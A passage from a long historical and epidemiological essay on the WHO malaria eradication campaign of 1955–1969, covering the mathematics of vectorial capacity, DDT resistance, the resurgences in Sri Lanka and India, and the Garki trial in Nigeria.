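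Halving the number of mosquitoes, by contrast, only halves vectorial capacity. A health service that relied on draining marshes would have to remove almost 98 per cent of mosquitoes to match the spraying in this example. Brady and colleagues add that the classical formula understates the benefit of killing adults, because mosquitoes that die young also lay fewer eggs.

Whether a 42-fold reduction is enough depends on how much malaria there was to begin with. The basic reproduction number, R0, is *C* multiplied by the number of days a person stays infectious and by the chance that an infectious bite causes an infection. In an illustrative case, a person stays infectious for 100 days, each infectious bite has a one-in-five chance of causing an infection, and each mosquito bites a human 0.3 times a day. With two mosquitoes per person, R0 is about 12, and spraying reduces the number of new infections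 per case to 0.3, so transmission ends. With ten mosquitoes per person, R0 is about 60, and the same spraying leaves 1.4 new infections per case, so malaria persists even though the insecticide has worked perfectly.

### Where mosquitoes rest and bite

The formula uses the same value of *p* for all mosquitoes. Smith and colleagues list other simplifying assumptions that models of this type share: one species of mosquito carries the parasite, mosquitoes bite people randomly and evenly, and a mosquito's risk of dying does not rise with age.

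Wall spraying changes *p* only for mosquitoes that touch a treated wall. To expect a large fall in the average *p*, planners had to assume that the mosquitoes carrying malaria came indoors, rested on the walls before or after biting, and stayed there long enough to pick up a fatal dose. They also had to assume that people spent the hours when mosquitoes bite in houses with walls to spray. Nomads did not, and the delegates in Athens listed them among the problems they wanted the experts to discuss.

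Spraying indoors can become much less effective if even a minority of mosquitoes avoid it. Suppose that a fifth of the mosquitoes always rest outdoors and their daily survival stays at 90 per cent. Vectorial capacity then falls less than fivefold, instead of 42-fold, because the outdoor mosquitoes contribute as much as before. In the place with two mosquitoes per person, each case would still cause about 2.6 others, and no amount of extra indoor spraying would change that. Brady and colleagues accept Macdonald's mathematics but conclude that other methods are often needed to fill such gaps.

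### The debate in Mexico City

By the time the proposal for a worldwide campaign reached the Assembly in Mexico City in May 1955, Fred Soper had already committed the Pan American Sanitary Bureau, which he ran, to eradicating malaria in the Americas with money from the US State Department. Paul Russell, a malariologist at the Rockefeller Foundation, told delegates that a worldwide campaign was under way whatever WHO decided, according to *The World Health Organization’s changing goals and expectations concerning malaria, 1948-2019* (Litsios, 2020).

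WHO's director-general, Marcolino Candau, argued for speed because prolonged and inconsistent use of DDT would probably breed resistant mosquitoes, though only after several years. He thought countries should therefore spray everywhere at once, eliminate the parasite and stop before resistance appeared. In a slower programme, DDT might stop working before the parasite was gone.

Supporters also argued that eradication would be cheaper in the long run. Iran, for example, expected eradication to cost nearly 30 per cent more per person each year than control, but for only five years. The extra would total about a year and a half of control spending per person, which the country would soon recover if it could then stop spraying and malaria did not return. But the total bill would rise much more steeply than the cost per person, because eradication had to cover all 40,000 malarious villages, whereas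 control had reached about 16,000.

Russell added a Cold War argument, that malaria could make a community vulnerable to "political germs" that destroyed freedom.

Critics doubted that eradication was feasible across vast areas with poor roads and no public health system. They said nobody properly understood what it would cost. Above all, nobody knew how to deal with malaria in tropical Africa, where it was most intense.

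They also worried about immunity. Where transmission is constant, people who survive repeated infections in childhood gain partial protection. If a campaign prevented infections for several years and then failed, malaria would return to a population less able to withstand it.

An older form of this argument had a deservedly bad reputation. D. Bagster Wilson, an English malariologist who worked in Africa, wrote in 1938 that doctors should not protect infants in the worst-affected areas, so that the survivors would acquire immunity. Litsios points out that this disregarded the children who fell ill and died. The critics in 1955 had a better argument, that starting protection and then interrupting it could be dangerous, and they could make it without claiming that childhood malaria was acceptable. Supporters could answer them only by ensuring that the campaign would not be interrupted, and they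 had no means of doing so.

The Assembly approved the campaign by an overwhelming majority but withheld some of the power and money its supporters wanted. A draft from 28 countries would have made WHO the "directing and coordinating authority". The final resolution instead let WHO give technical advice and coordinate resources. A special account would collect voluntary contributions, but in November the British health minister told Parliament that his government did not propose to make a separate contribution (Hansard, 1955). The same Assembly rejected a proposal to eradicate smallpox as unrealistic.

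The objection about Africa was the hardest to answer, because it undermined the argument about cost. If malaria survived there, other countries could eliminate it but would have to keep guarding against its return indefinitely. Candau himself said in 1959 that the money would be wasted unless the problem was solved everywhere, but the campaign still had no plan for Africa as a whole.

### The four phases

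WHO's Expert Committee on Malaria turned the decision into a plan in 1956, with Macdonald as rapporteur (the member who drafts the report). Each country would pass through four phases. *Measuring malaria endemicity from intense to interrupted transmission* (Hay, Smith and Snow, 2008) reconstructs the timetable and the tests for moving from one phase to the next.

| Phase | Planned length | Main work | Condition for moving on |
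|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 1–2 years | Test people for parasites, survey houses, plan the spraying | A judgement that spraying could end transmission in 3–4 years |
| Attack | 3–4 years | Spray every house in the malarious area | Under 0.5, later 0.1, infections per 1,000 people a year, with adequate blood testing |
| Consolidation | At least 3 years | Stop general spraying; find and treat the remaining cases | Three years without local transmission |
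| Maintenance | Indefinite | General health services watch for imported cases | None |

Planners based the length of the attack phase on the biology of malaria. They allowed 12 to 18 months for spraying to interrupt transmission. Existing infections then had to run their course, which would take another 12 to 18 months for *Plasmodium falciparum*, the most dangerous malaria parasite, and two years or more for *Plasmodium vivax*, which can lie dormant in the liver and cause relapses. At first, the planners did not intend to use drugs to clear these infections faster.

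The timetable left almost no margin for delay. Experts usually expected resistance to appear after three or four years of spraying, which was also the expected length of the attack phase. A country that missed some houses in its first year and had to spray for two extra years would still be spraying when, as Candau had warned, DDT might fail.

Staff could check whether transmission had stopped by testing people's blood from one year to the next. If nobody catches malaria and existing infections last about 200 days on average, around 16 per cent of them will remain after a year. WHO's criteria for complete interruption used this figure for people over three. There should also be no heavy infections and no infected infants, since a baby born after spraying began could only have been infected recently.

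The best-known thresholds were for ending general spraying. The Expert Committee had at first suggested intensifying the search for cases once their number fell to "manageable proportions". Campaign managers found this too vague and asked for figures. The committee gave them three:

- fewer than 0.5 detected infections per 1,000 people a year, which it later lowered to 0.1;
- blood tests each year on more than 10 per cent of the population in malarious areas;
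- parasites in fewer than 5 per cent of the blood samples.

In a district of 100,000 people, the stricter limit meant fewer than ten infections a year. If staff tested the minimum of 10,000 people, at most one sample in 1,000 could be positive, so the 5 per cent limit added nothing. Staff also had to sample the right people, because a programme could easily collect 10,000 samples from towns and roadside villages while missing transmission in remote settlements. Hay and colleagues report that the committee lowered the limit because national programmes often overestimated how thoroughly they were searching, and outbreaks were common when programmes stopped spraying at the higher limit.

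During consolidation, workers visited homes regularly to look for people with fever. They treated suspected cases without waiting for laboratory results, using drugs meant to kill every parasite, including those in the liver. To enter the maintenance phase, a country had to attribute each new case to something other than continuing local transmission, such as a relapse or an infection caught abroad.

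The planners gave no numbers for two important judgements. They never specified how much malaria was too much for spraying to overcome, although the decision to begin depended on it. They also told countries in the maintenance phase to assess how likely travellers or mosquitoes were to bring the parasite back, and how readily it would then spread, but did not explain how to measure either.

### One plan for every country

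The Expert Committee wanted separate malaria organisations, free from ordinary bureaucracy, that could spray with near-perfect coverage. It also assumed that science had already supplied everything necessary. According to Nájera and colleagues, the campaign therefore treated further research as superfluous and tried to prevent local departures from the central plan. Malariologists, who had been field scientists investigating why transmission persisted in a particular place, became managers of vehicles, insecticide and spraymen.

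WHO set up centres to train new malariologists, preferably young ones. Campaign leaders regarded older malariologists' experience as unnecessary, and even harmful if they kept adjusting the strategy to local conditions. A regional director of UNICEF, the UN children's fund, called control "a primitive technique". Programmes stopped draining marshes and protecting people from bites, and international money went only to countries that accepted both WHO's goal and its methods.

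Drainage was still useful alongside spraying, although Macdonald's result showed that halving the number of mosquitoes has a small effect compared with shortening their lives. The effects of combined measures multiply, as they did in the smallpox campaign, so drainage helped most where spraying alone fell just short of ending transmission. In the earlier example with ten mosquitoes per person, spraying left 1.4 new infections per case. Removing half the mosquitoes as well would reduce this to 0.7 and end transmission.

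The emphasis on discipline owed much to Soper. In 1930 he took charge of a yellow fever campaign in Brazil, where inspectors followed fixed routes through mapped zones and supervisors checked their work. He once dismissed an inspector who was not at an arsenal when it exploded, because the man should have been visiting it at the time. By 1933 *Aedes aegypti*, the mosquito that carries yellow fever in cities, had disappeared from many towns on the north-eastern coast, although nobody had planned to eradicate it. In his lecture notes *Administration is Essence of Eradication* (1965), Soper wrote that this success had "involved the discovery and application of nothing new".

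Research had, however, changed the course of Soper's own campaign against yellow fever. His paper *Rehabilitation of the Eradication Concept in Prevention of Communicable Diseases* describes how his staff collected liver samples from people who had died after short fevers. The samples led to the discovery that yellow fever also circulated among forest animals, so his original aim of eradicating the virus had always been impossible. He switched to eradicating the mosquito. He also told students that good administration meant constantly adapting measures to changing conditions. The malaria campaign followed his discipline more closely than his practice of checking whether the plan was right.

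A standard plan let WHO train staff quickly and compare countries, and in some places it worked roughly on schedule. According to Jones (2013), in *A ‘Textbook Pattern’*, Jamaica began its programme in 1958 and WHO declared the island free of malaria in 1965, though she also finds many of the usual faults of top-down campaigns there.

A country with enough expertise could go its own way, as Venezuela did. Arnoldo Gabaldón, who ran its malaria programme, had chaired meetings of WHO's Expert Committee but ignored much of the resulting strategy. He kept spraying in areas the government had declared free of malaria, arguing that this prevented the disease from returning. WHO objected that the spraying might be hiding continued transmission, and eventually classified Venezuela as a special case. Gabaldón had a reasonable argument for spraying where reinfection was likely, but his independence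 also let him neglect the search for cases. *Malaria Control and Elimination, Venezuela, 1800s–1970s* reports that a WHO review in 1968 found 94 of 385 municipalities had prepared no blood samples since 1960.

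## Why did the malaria campaign fail, and how much was resistance to blame?

The malaria campaign did not eradicate the disease, but it helped to end transmission across much of the world. Malaria was endemic in 143 countries in 1950, and 37 of them, including 27 in Europe and the Americas, were free of it by 1978, according to the Roll Back Malaria Partnership's *Eliminating Malaria* (2011). About 1.8 billion people lived in malarious areas in 1955. Baird's *Essential guidance on malaria elimination in its history* (2019) reports that by 1969 transmission had ended in places that were home to 0.7 billion of them. It also cites an estimate that malaria deaths worldwide had fallen by 80 per cent.

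Most of the countries that eliminated malaria have kept it out. *Malaria resurgence* (Cohen, Smith and colleagues, 2012) compared a list of 50 successful programmes, mostly from the campaign years, with its own list of places where malaria had returned. Only Mauritius, South Korea, Armenia and other former Soviet republics were on both.

The campaign does not deserve all the credit for malaria's retreat, which Nájera and colleagues point out occurred mostly in areas that already had good control programmes. They add that the countries on WHO's official register of successes had not originally been highly malarious, although some had districts with intense transmission. Spraying worked fastest where transmission was low and seasonal, the country had decent infrastructure, and mosquitoes tended to rest on walls.

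Mosquitoes became resistant to DDT, as the planners had feared from the beginning, and parasites became resistant to chloroquine, then the standard drug. Resistance is a common explanation for the failure elsewhere, but it does little to explain the campaign's largest gap, which was tropical Africa, or how its best-known collapse, in Sri Lanka, began.

### Tropical Africa

WHO's African regional committee was the only one that declined to endorse the plan. It judged that its member countries could not yet spray thoroughly enough, and doubted that they could ever find the remaining cases when transmission was so intense. In November 1955, within six months of the worldwide campaign's approval, a conference in Lagos supported leaving out Africa south of the Sahara for the time being, and the campaign therefore excluded the region with the worst malaria.

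Several African countries ran pilot projects instead. According to the Roll Back Malaria Partnership, the results ranged from good in areas with seasonal malaria to very poor in savannah where people caught it all year round. Only the islands of Mauritius and Réunion eliminated the disease. In 1969, just over 4 million of the 220 million people in the originally malarious parts of Africa, less than 2 per cent, lived where transmission had ended.

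WHO began to support "pre-eradication programmes" in the early 1960s, mainly for Africa, to build up health services before a country started spraying. Nobody had worked out the minimum service needed. Cameroon's delegate told the Assembly in 1962 that this stage would probably last several years, and that no country could go further until its neighbours were ready too.

Soper, by then retired, thought WHO had invented the new stage to move the cost of surveillance from the malaria budget to the general health services, as Litsios found from Soper's diaries. Soper expected clinics to treat the patients who came to them but neglect house-to-house searches. His worry was reasonable, but a separate malaria service would also have needed money for as long as the parasite could return from a neighbouring country.

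### Surveillance and money

Elsewhere, the plan required countries to stop spraying and then find every remaining case. By the mid-1950s many malariologists knew how to run a spraying programme, but according to Nájera and colleagues nobody had a clear idea how to organise surveillance that could detect the last cases. The general health services were eventually supposed to take over the search, but they barely existed in many rural areas and often had little contact with the separate malaria organisations.

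An observation by Nájera, quoted by the Roll Back Malaria Partnership, supports this explanation. Malaria rarely returned to countries that had eliminated it through control programmes begun before 1955, but it often returned where the new, separate organisations had apparently succeeded. Long experience probably helped, although the older programmes also tended to be in places where malaria was easier to eliminate.

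Meanwhile the campaign was losing its main donor, the United States, which had provided most of the $20.3 million that 44 countries paid into WHO's special malaria account over seven years. Nájera and colleagues say that American contributions stopped in 1963. Litsios writes that Congress approved no more money after 1961, while *The Third Ten Years of the World Health Organization* (Litsios 2008) dates the account's dramatic fall to 1965. These dates may mark stages of one decline, since money takes time to pass from a legislature to an international account and then to the field. Politicians were frustrated by the slow results and had become more interested in family planning and smallpox. UNICEF's support had already peaked in 1959, at $8.8 million.

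WHO then had to pay for malaria work from its regular budget, so member states began to examine the programme more closely. WHO also had less money for the technical advice that many countries depended on.

Malaria had already rebounded in the western Kenyan highlands after outside support ended. Three rounds of spraying with dieldrin, another long-lasting insecticide, had reduced the share of people infected to between 0.5 and 2 per cent. In 1957 the local government took over the cost, which equalled the district's entire health budget. It stopped the spraying, and by 1959 malaria had risen strikingly.

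### Sri Lanka from 17 cases to half a million

Ceylon (now Sri Lanka) seemed ideal for the campaign. It was an island with one main malaria mosquito, *Anopheles culicifacies*, which transmitted the parasite rather inefficiently and usually rested indoors after feeding. *On the road to eliminate malaria in Sri Lanka* describes a postal service that could deliver blood samples from anywhere in the country to the central laboratory within 24 hours.

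Sri Lanka began spraying DDT in 1945, and malaria cases fell from an estimated 2.8 million in 1946 to 91,990 in 1953. An early warning came in 1954, when the authorities cut back spraying because cases were declining. Malaria rose and they had to send the spraying teams back, according to *Malaria Control and Elimination in Sri Lanka*.

The country joined the worldwide campaign in 1958 and skipped the preparation phase because it already had the staff and facilities. In May 1960 a survey covering a fifth of the island's infants found no infections, an early sign that transmission had stopped. In 1963 the country recorded 17 cases, 11 caught abroad and 6 caught locally.

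In April 1963 Ceylon's government stopped spraying everywhere except around jungle areas. New cases appeared within months, and teams resumed work in the affected places. But in 1964 the country formally entered the consolidation phase and disbanded many of its spraying teams, according to *Analysis of Historical Trends and Recent Elimination of Malaria from Sri Lanka*. Annual cases rose from 150 in 1964 to 538,000 in 1969.

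Cases rose about fivefold a year on average for five years, but in the early years the numbers still looked small. In a country of about 10 million people, 150 cases is 0.015 per 1,000, far below 0.1, the stricter of WHO's two limits for ending general spraying. Those limits covered only the number of cases in a year, but the danger was how fast that number was growing.

Sri Lanka's surveillance system failed to respond to four years of clear deterioration, from 1963 to 1967. It also took no account of 30 years of knowledge about the island's epidemics, which had come every three to five years. The worst, in 1934–35, killed about 80,000 people. The island's main malaria mosquito, *Anopheles culicifacies*, breeds in clean, still or slow-moving water. In a drought, rivers shrink into pools where it can multiply, and it spreads into parts of the country that usually have little malaria.

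Other problems added to the risk. WHO's *The story of Malaria-Free Sri Lanka* (2017) mentions a lack of funding and poor surveillance of scattered jungle settlements where the parasite had survived. People were also moving around the country for mining and farming. In 1967 *Plasmodium vivax*, the parasite that can lie dormant in the liver, broke out in two places and then spread across nearly three-fifths of the country. It caused about 99.9 per cent of the infections.

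DDT resistance cannot easily explain how the epidemic began. *Contextualizing Public Health Interventions in Eliminating Endemic Diseases* reports that tests published by the national Anti-Malaria Campaign in 1967 and 1968 found DDT still effective. Four centres reported varying degrees of resistance at the start of 1969, more than a year into the epidemic.

Fear of resistance did contribute, however. *Prevention of re-establishment of malaria* reports that the authorities in Ceylon stopped using DDT partly to prevent resistance and partly out of overconfidence. Stopping was consistent with WHO's plan, but the plan was sound only if surveillance could replace spraying, which it could not do in Ceylon.

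Sources disagree about how well DDT worked when the teams returned. WHO credits it with helping to contain the epidemic, while *Prevention of re-establishment of malaria* reports that widespread resistance made it ineffective. Both may be right, but about different years. Resistant mosquitoes had spread widely by 1974–75, when cases rose rapidly again, and in 1977 Sri Lanka replaced DDT with malathion, an unrelated insecticide. *On the road to eliminate malaria in Sri Lanka* says it is unclear exactly why the campaign failed, because few documents survive and nobody preserved mosquitoes or parasites for later analysis. Even so, malaria was increasing before anyone on the island detected resistance.

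### The Assembly accepts control

By 1966 the World Health Assembly was complaining that progress was slower than it had hoped. The review it requested the following year showed that more and more areas had to return from surveillance to spraying. An epidemic then discredited Ceylon, which had served as a model for training malariologists.

Meeting in Boston on 24 July 1969, the Assembly changed the strategy. It said that where eradication did not yet seem feasible, control was "a necessary and valid step towards the ultimate goal of eradication". According to Litsios, many delegates from developing countries had wanted the worldwide campaign to continue. Keeping eradication as the ultimate goal probably made the change easier to accept.

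It also made the change harder to carry out. In a 1975 paper, WHO's staff admitted that nobody connected with the programme had been psychologically prepared to accept even partial failure. They concluded that keeping global eradication as the objective had probably been a mistake when that goal was out of reach for decades.

UNICEF and other agencies moved their money to general health programmes once it was clear that eradication would take a long time. Control needed steady funding, but many donors had agreed to pay for malaria work because they expected it to end. Oil shortages in the 1970s raised the price of insecticides. To preserve past gains, many programmes kept spraying the areas they already protected best and had few resources left for the places with the most malaria.

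Baird argues that the campaign had no fallback plan because it had abandoned older methods that relied on knowledge of local mosquitoes. In Java before 1945, the malariologist Raden Soesilo found that mosquito larvae in flooded rice fields peaked at particular times, and had farmers flush the fields then. The share of people with enlarged spleens, a sign of repeated malaria, fell from about 90 per cent to less than 5 per cent within a decade. A later review estimated that environmental methods reduced malaria by 88 per cent on average where people used them. These results are good evidence that a fallback for control existed, but weaker evidence for Baird's further claim that such methods could have completed elimination in 1969. An 88 per cent reduction still leaves many cases, and the average presumably comes from places where the landscape suited these methods.

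### How resistance evolves

Resistance to DDT can spread from a few mosquitoes that already carry a gene that helps them survive it. Spraying makes mosquitoes without the gene more likely to die before they can lay eggs, so a larger share of the next generation inherits the gene.

Suppose one mosquito in 10,000 is resistant, so the ratio of resistant to susceptible mosquitoes is 1 to 9,999. Suppose also that spraying doubles this ratio every generation. After *n* generations it is 2ⁿ to 9,999. Since 2¹³ is 8,192 and 2¹⁴ is 16,384, resistant mosquitoes become the majority after 14 generations.

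| Generations of spraying | Resistant mosquitoes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 7 | 1.3% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 14 | 62% |
| 20 | 99% |

Resistance is therefore hard to detect until it is almost too late. Resistant mosquitoes would need about 14 generations to become a majority, and after seven, a sample of 50 mosquitoes would still include no resistant ones about half the time. Ceylon's reassuring tests of 1967 and 1968 may have missed some resistant mosquitoes for this reason.

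A rarer gene at the start delays resistance only slightly. If one mosquito in a million carried it at first, more than half would carry it after 20 generations instead of 14. The strength of selection matters much more. If spraying raised the odds of carrying the gene by only 20 per cent a generation, reaching half from the original starting frequency would take 51 generations. Selection is weaker when some mosquitoes rest outdoors or in unsprayed houses, where susceptible ones survive and breed. But these mosquitoes also keep transmitting malaria, so the thorough spraying that is most likely to end transmission also produces resistance fastest.

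How soon resistant mosquitoes become the majority depends on how many generations the spraying affects each year. With five generations a year, it would happen during the third year, close to the three or four years that experts expected in the 1950s. This estimate is simplified, since resistance in real populations may depend on several genes and often gives only partial protection.

Farmers made resistance worse by using DDT on crops. Many malaria mosquitoes breed on farmland, and *Global Status of DDT and Its Alternatives for Use in Vector Control* reports that researchers considered agricultural use a major cause of resistance. A health service could stop spraying houses on schedule and still have resistant mosquitoes because nearby farmers were still using DDT. Since 1946, scientists have reported some degree of DDT resistance in more than 50 species of *Anopheles*.

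Malaria can start spreading again long before most mosquitoes are resistant. In the earlier example with two mosquitoes per person, each case caused about 12 new infections without spraying and 0.3 with it. If some mosquitoes are fully resistant and live as long as they did before the spraying, the number of new infections per case is roughly:

12 × (share resistant) + 0.3 × (share susceptible)

This rises above one when only about 6 per cent of mosquitoes are resistant, which happens in the tenth generation in the table. On these assumptions, a programme would have about nine generations to finish. It would have longer if mosquitoes were only partly resistant.

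### When resistance appeared

Mosquitoes became resistant to DDT at very different times in different countries. Greece had resistant mosquitoes in 1951, four years before the worldwide campaign started. India's main rural malaria mosquito, *Anopheles culicifacies*, was resistant in 1959, according to *Malaria Vector Bionomics*. Scientists in Ceylon first found resistance in the same species ten years later. In Nicaragua, resistance to DDT and dieldrin helped defeat the eradication programme in 1960.

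In southern Mexico, part of the problem was how the mosquitoes behaved. Researchers confirmed that mosquitoes there were avoiding contact with the insecticide, and in the mid-1960s the campaign at last recognised that it had "problem areas". A mosquito that leaves before picking up a fatal dose can survive spraying without tolerating DDT. Spraying may favour insects that do this, but some may have done it before any spraying began. In that case the method would have been unsuitable from the start, and finishing the campaign sooner would not have helped.

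Doctors in Venezuela and Thailand began reporting in the late 1950s that chloroquine had failed to cure some patients, and researchers confirmed resistance in 1960. Campaign planners paid little attention to it because they expected spraying to end transmission. Drugs became more important once spraying stopped, since health workers then had to clear the parasite from every remaining case. But chloroquine resistance is unlikely to explain Ceylon's epidemic. Almost all the infections there were *P. vivax*, and when doctors eventually found resistance on the island in 1984, it was in *P. falciparum*.

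### What caused 75 resurgences?

Cohen and colleagues tried to measure how often resistance was to blame when malaria returned. In August 2011 they searched databases for reports, in English, French or Spanish, of malaria "resurging" or "re-emerging". They screened 927 records and kept 208. They counted a rise in malaria as a resurgence only if it lasted more than one year or season and there was evidence that control measures had earlier reduced the disease.

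They found 75 resurgences in 61 countries. Two reviewers then sorted every suggested cause into one of three groups:

| Type of cause | Resurgences | Share of 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened control programme | 68 | 91% |
| Conditions more favourable to transmission, such as migration or new irrigation | 44 | 59% |
| Technical problems, mainly resistance to insecticides or drugs | 24 | 32% |

Lack of money or other resources was the most common reason for a weakened programme and played a part in about half of all the resurgences. Sometimes the shortage followed from success, as in Thailand, where donors phased out their support in 1970 after the share of blood samples containing parasites had fallen to 1.7 per cent. Within six years the share had risen to 8 per cent. In 17 cases the authorities or sponsors stopped control measures deliberately. Zanzibar had reduced infection from 76 per cent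 of people in 1957 to under 5 per cent in 1967. Its president, Sheikh Karume, then suspended spraying because he believed Africans were "malaria-proof". By 1973 infection on the main island had risen to 54 per cent.

The percentages add up to far more than 100 because most resurgences had several suggested causes. All but seven of the 75 involved a weakened programme, so at least 17 of the 24 linked to technical problems did too. The review therefore does not show that resistance alone caused a third of the resurgences, or that weak programmes alone caused nine-tenths.

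The categories also influence each other. DDT was among the cheapest insecticides, so resistance could force a country to buy more expensive ones. If the country then ran out of money, its malaria programme would weaken, and a historian might reasonably blame the shortage of funds. In Nicaragua, resistance and a shortage of funds occurred at the same time.

The evidence for most of the suggested causes was thin. Cohen and colleagues recorded every cause that an article suggested, even if the article merely asserted it. Only 45 of the 273 suggestions (16 per cent) were based on in-depth analysis. Of these, 27 concerned weakened programmes, 15 conditions for transmission and only three technical problems. These categories rank in the same order in the full set, which is somewhat reassuring, but three well-supported claims about technical problems are too few to show how often resistance mattered.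 One of the better-supported findings, linking drug resistance to malaria in South Africa, is about the 1990s.

Many of the other events also had nothing to do with the worldwide campaign. The review covers 75 resurgences, from Spain in 1936 to Panama in 2001, and only 17 of them began between 1955 and 1969, yet Baird cites its figures as though they described the campaign's era. The review also gives a small resurgence the same weight as one with millions of cases. And since it includes only places where malaria first fell and then rose, it leaves out those where resistance or anything else kept a programme from making progress.

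Cohen and colleagues also argue that if resistance had been the main cause, reversing the resurgences would have been extremely difficult. Yet determined programmes did reverse some. Indonesia had both insecticide and drug resistance, but it greatly reduced malaria again by intensifying its measures. Madagascar, where malaria returned after an eradication campaign, brought it back under control by resuming DDT spraying. These cases show that programmes could often overcome resistance by spending enough, but not that poorer countries could afford to do so.

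### Shortages and resistance in India

India had one of the largest early resurgences. It had an estimated 75 million malaria cases in 1947 and reported fewer than 50,000 in 1961. Cases were still only about 100,000 in 1965 but rose to about 6 million in 1976.

The US aid agency USAID had supplied India with DDT from the end of the 1950s. After it stopped, India could neither make nor buy enough, and in 1965–66 the programme lacked more than 30 per cent of the DDT it needed. Cohen and colleagues consider this shortage a key factor in the resurgence. They report that resistance was widespread, but that a detailed study from 1986 did not treat it as a primary cause because DDT still worked partially and other insecticides were effective.

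A shortage and resistance can have the same effect on malaria. In the formula above, if 30 per cent of mosquitoes survive, each case causes almost four others, whether the mosquitoes survived because they are resistant or because nobody sprayed the houses where they rest. The number of malaria cases therefore cannot show which problem was responsible, but the order of events helps.

| | Ceylon (Sri Lanka) | India |
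|---|---|---|
| DDT resistance found in the main mosquito | 1969 | 1959 |
| Very low case count | 17 in 1963 | Fewer than 50,000 in 1961 |
| Spraying weakened | From April 1963, by decision | 1965–66, for lack of DDT |
| Start of resurgence, according to Cohen and colleagues | 1964 | 1965 |
| Later high | 538,000 in 1969 | About 6 million in 1976 |

In Ceylon, resistance appeared after malaria had returned. In India, it appeared several years before the resurgence, but cases stayed low until DDT ran short. In both countries, malaria resurged when spraying declined, which suggests that the decline triggered the resurgence.

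India still had fewer than 350,000 cases in 1969, so most of the increase to 6 million came in the 1970s, long after the shortage of 1965–66. India introduced malathion in 1969, but by 1973 mosquitoes in Gujarat were resistant to that too, which weakens the argument that alternatives were available, at least in that state. *A historical perspective of malaria policy and control in India* lists growing insecticide resistance first among the causes of the 1976 peak, along with urbanisation, migration, and financial and management problems. The original plan had covered only rural areas, although other mosquitoes also spread malaria in the towns, and the surveillance service had too few trained staff.

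Resistance probably made malaria's resurgence in India larger and more expensive to reverse, although the evidence does not allow a reliable estimate of how much. A lack of DDT better explains why the resurgence began.

### Places where transmission never stopped

Malaria returned to India and Ceylon because spraying had held transmission down without changing the conditions that allowed it. More years of spraying, or a surveillance system that reacted quickly, might have prevented the disease's return.

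That would not have been enough in much of tropical Africa, where transmission had continued even during spraying. At Garki in northern Nigeria, spraying and mass drug treatment together greatly reduced infection but did not end transmission. As in the earlier example with ten mosquitoes per person, a method could work as intended and still not stop the disease from spreading. More money for the same method would have improved control there, but probably would not have eliminated malaria.

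In other places the teams could not spray. Nomads had no walls, and some communities refused to let the teams in. According to Nájera and colleagues, the campaign generally disregarded the social and cultural reasons for these refusals. In French Guiana people lost confidence in spraying, reportedly because cockroaches and other household pests had become resistant to the insecticide, even though it might still have killed mosquitoes.

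The case for blaming resistance is strongest in countries such as Nicaragua, where it weakened the main insecticides while the programme was still trying to eliminate malaria and could not afford replacements. But without resistance, the campaign would still have had no workable method for the African savannah, and Ceylon would still have stopped spraying before it could reliably detect malaria's return.

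## Can a disease be held down indefinitely?

Controlling malaria means holding it below the level to which it would return if the effort stopped. A simple model shows how that works. Suppose that each case would cause five others if nobody else had malaria, and that people who recover can catch it again. As the parasite spreads, more infectious bites land on people who already carry it. Once 80 per cent of people are carriers, only one of the five bites reaches somebody new. Each case then merely replaces itself, and infection stays at 80 per cent. In general, if each case would cause *R* others, the share of people infected settles at:

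1 − 1/*R*

If a control programme lowers *R* from 5 to 1.25, infection falls to 20 per cent and stays there, however long the programme continues. If the programme stops, *R* returns to 5 and infection climbs back to 80 per cent. Malaria disappears only if *R* stays below one for long enough.

The formula also shows why intense malaria is so hard to reduce. Cutting *R* by 90 per cent, from 100 to 10, lowers the share of people infected only from 99 to 90 per cent, but the same percentage cut from 5 to 0.5 ends transmission. The model leaves out immunity and the seasons, which matter a great deal in practice, but a trial in northern Nigeria found much the same pattern.

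### The Garki trial

WHO and the Nigerian government ran the trial from 1969 to 1976 in Garki, a rural district in the dry savanna of Kano State. Spraying had worked poorly in similar places, and nobody had established why. *The Garki Project* (Molineaux and Gramiccia, 1980) lists possible reasons, including missed houses, resistant mosquitoes, insecticide soaking into mud walls, and infected people arriving from unsprayed villages. The staff used more thorough and expensive methods than an ordinary programme could afford, so that they could rule out some of these explanations if malaria persisted. The project cost slightly over $6 million.

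The researchers first measured malaria for 18 months without intervening. Vectorial capacity was about a thousand times the minimum needed to sustain the disease. From April 1972 to October 1973, which included two wet seasons, they tried three treatments in some villages and left others untreated for comparison.

| Treatment | Villages | People | *P. falciparum* infection during treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
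| Spraying only | 104 | 32,828 | About 25% lower than expected |
| Spraying, and drugs every 10 weeks | 54 | 14,129 | 2% in the dry season, up to 28% in the wet |
| Spraying, and drugs every 2 weeks in the wet season and every 10 in the dry | 6 | 1,810 | 1% in the dry season, up to 5% in the wet |

The teams sprayed propoxur, an insecticide unrelated to DDT, every two months before and during the wet seasons. In the second and third groups, they also offered two antimalarial drugs in combination to everybody, healthy or ill, except infants who had not yet caught malaria. Any new infection among these infants showed that transmission was continuing. In the third group, the teams also carried out a small amount of treatment against mosquito larvae.

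Control reduced infant mortality and children's fevers, but none of the treatments interrupted transmission for long. With the drugs, infection dropped quickly, then rose and fell with the seasons around a lower level. Molineaux and Gramiccia concluded that continuing the drug rounds would probably not have lowered that level further. More spraying might have helped somewhat in the villages that had started with the fewest mosquitoes.

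The best explanation for the result was that too many of the local mosquitoes rested outdoors, probably in part because of their genes. Resistance could not explain it, because propoxur killed the mosquitoes that touched it and a separate test showed that the drugs worked against the local parasites. Mosquitoes flying in from outside were not the main problem either, since spraying worked about as well near the edge of the treated area as in the middle. Spraying reduced vectorial capacity by about 90 per cent, but the starting level was so high that the remaining capacity was still roughly a hundred times too high.

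Some carriers remained infectious throughout the drug rounds. About 85 per cent of people took the drugs in each round of the most intensive treatment, but those who missed one round tended to miss others. If a different 15 per cent had missed each round, few people would have gone untreated for long.

### What happened when the treatment stopped

After October 1973 the researchers followed the villages that had received the most drugs. To protect the villagers, staff gave children under ten four rounds of chloroquine in the 1974 wet season and offered treatment to anyone with a fever. Infection still returned that season to the level in the untreated villages. Antibody levels in the villagers' blood fell and rose again in the same way, according to *Measuring changes in transmission of neglected tropical diseases, malaria, and enteric pathogens*.

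Among people older than about ten, infection temporarily rose above the level in the untreated villages, even though mosquitoes were still giving them fewer infectious bites than before the trial. These people had apparently lost some of their ability to suppress the parasite. Fever did not become more common at Garki, although the critics of 1955 had feared that interrupted control would leave people more vulnerable to illness. This is only partly reassuring, because 18 months of control gave people little time to lose immunity. Molineaux and Gramiccia said they could not predict the effect of longer control.

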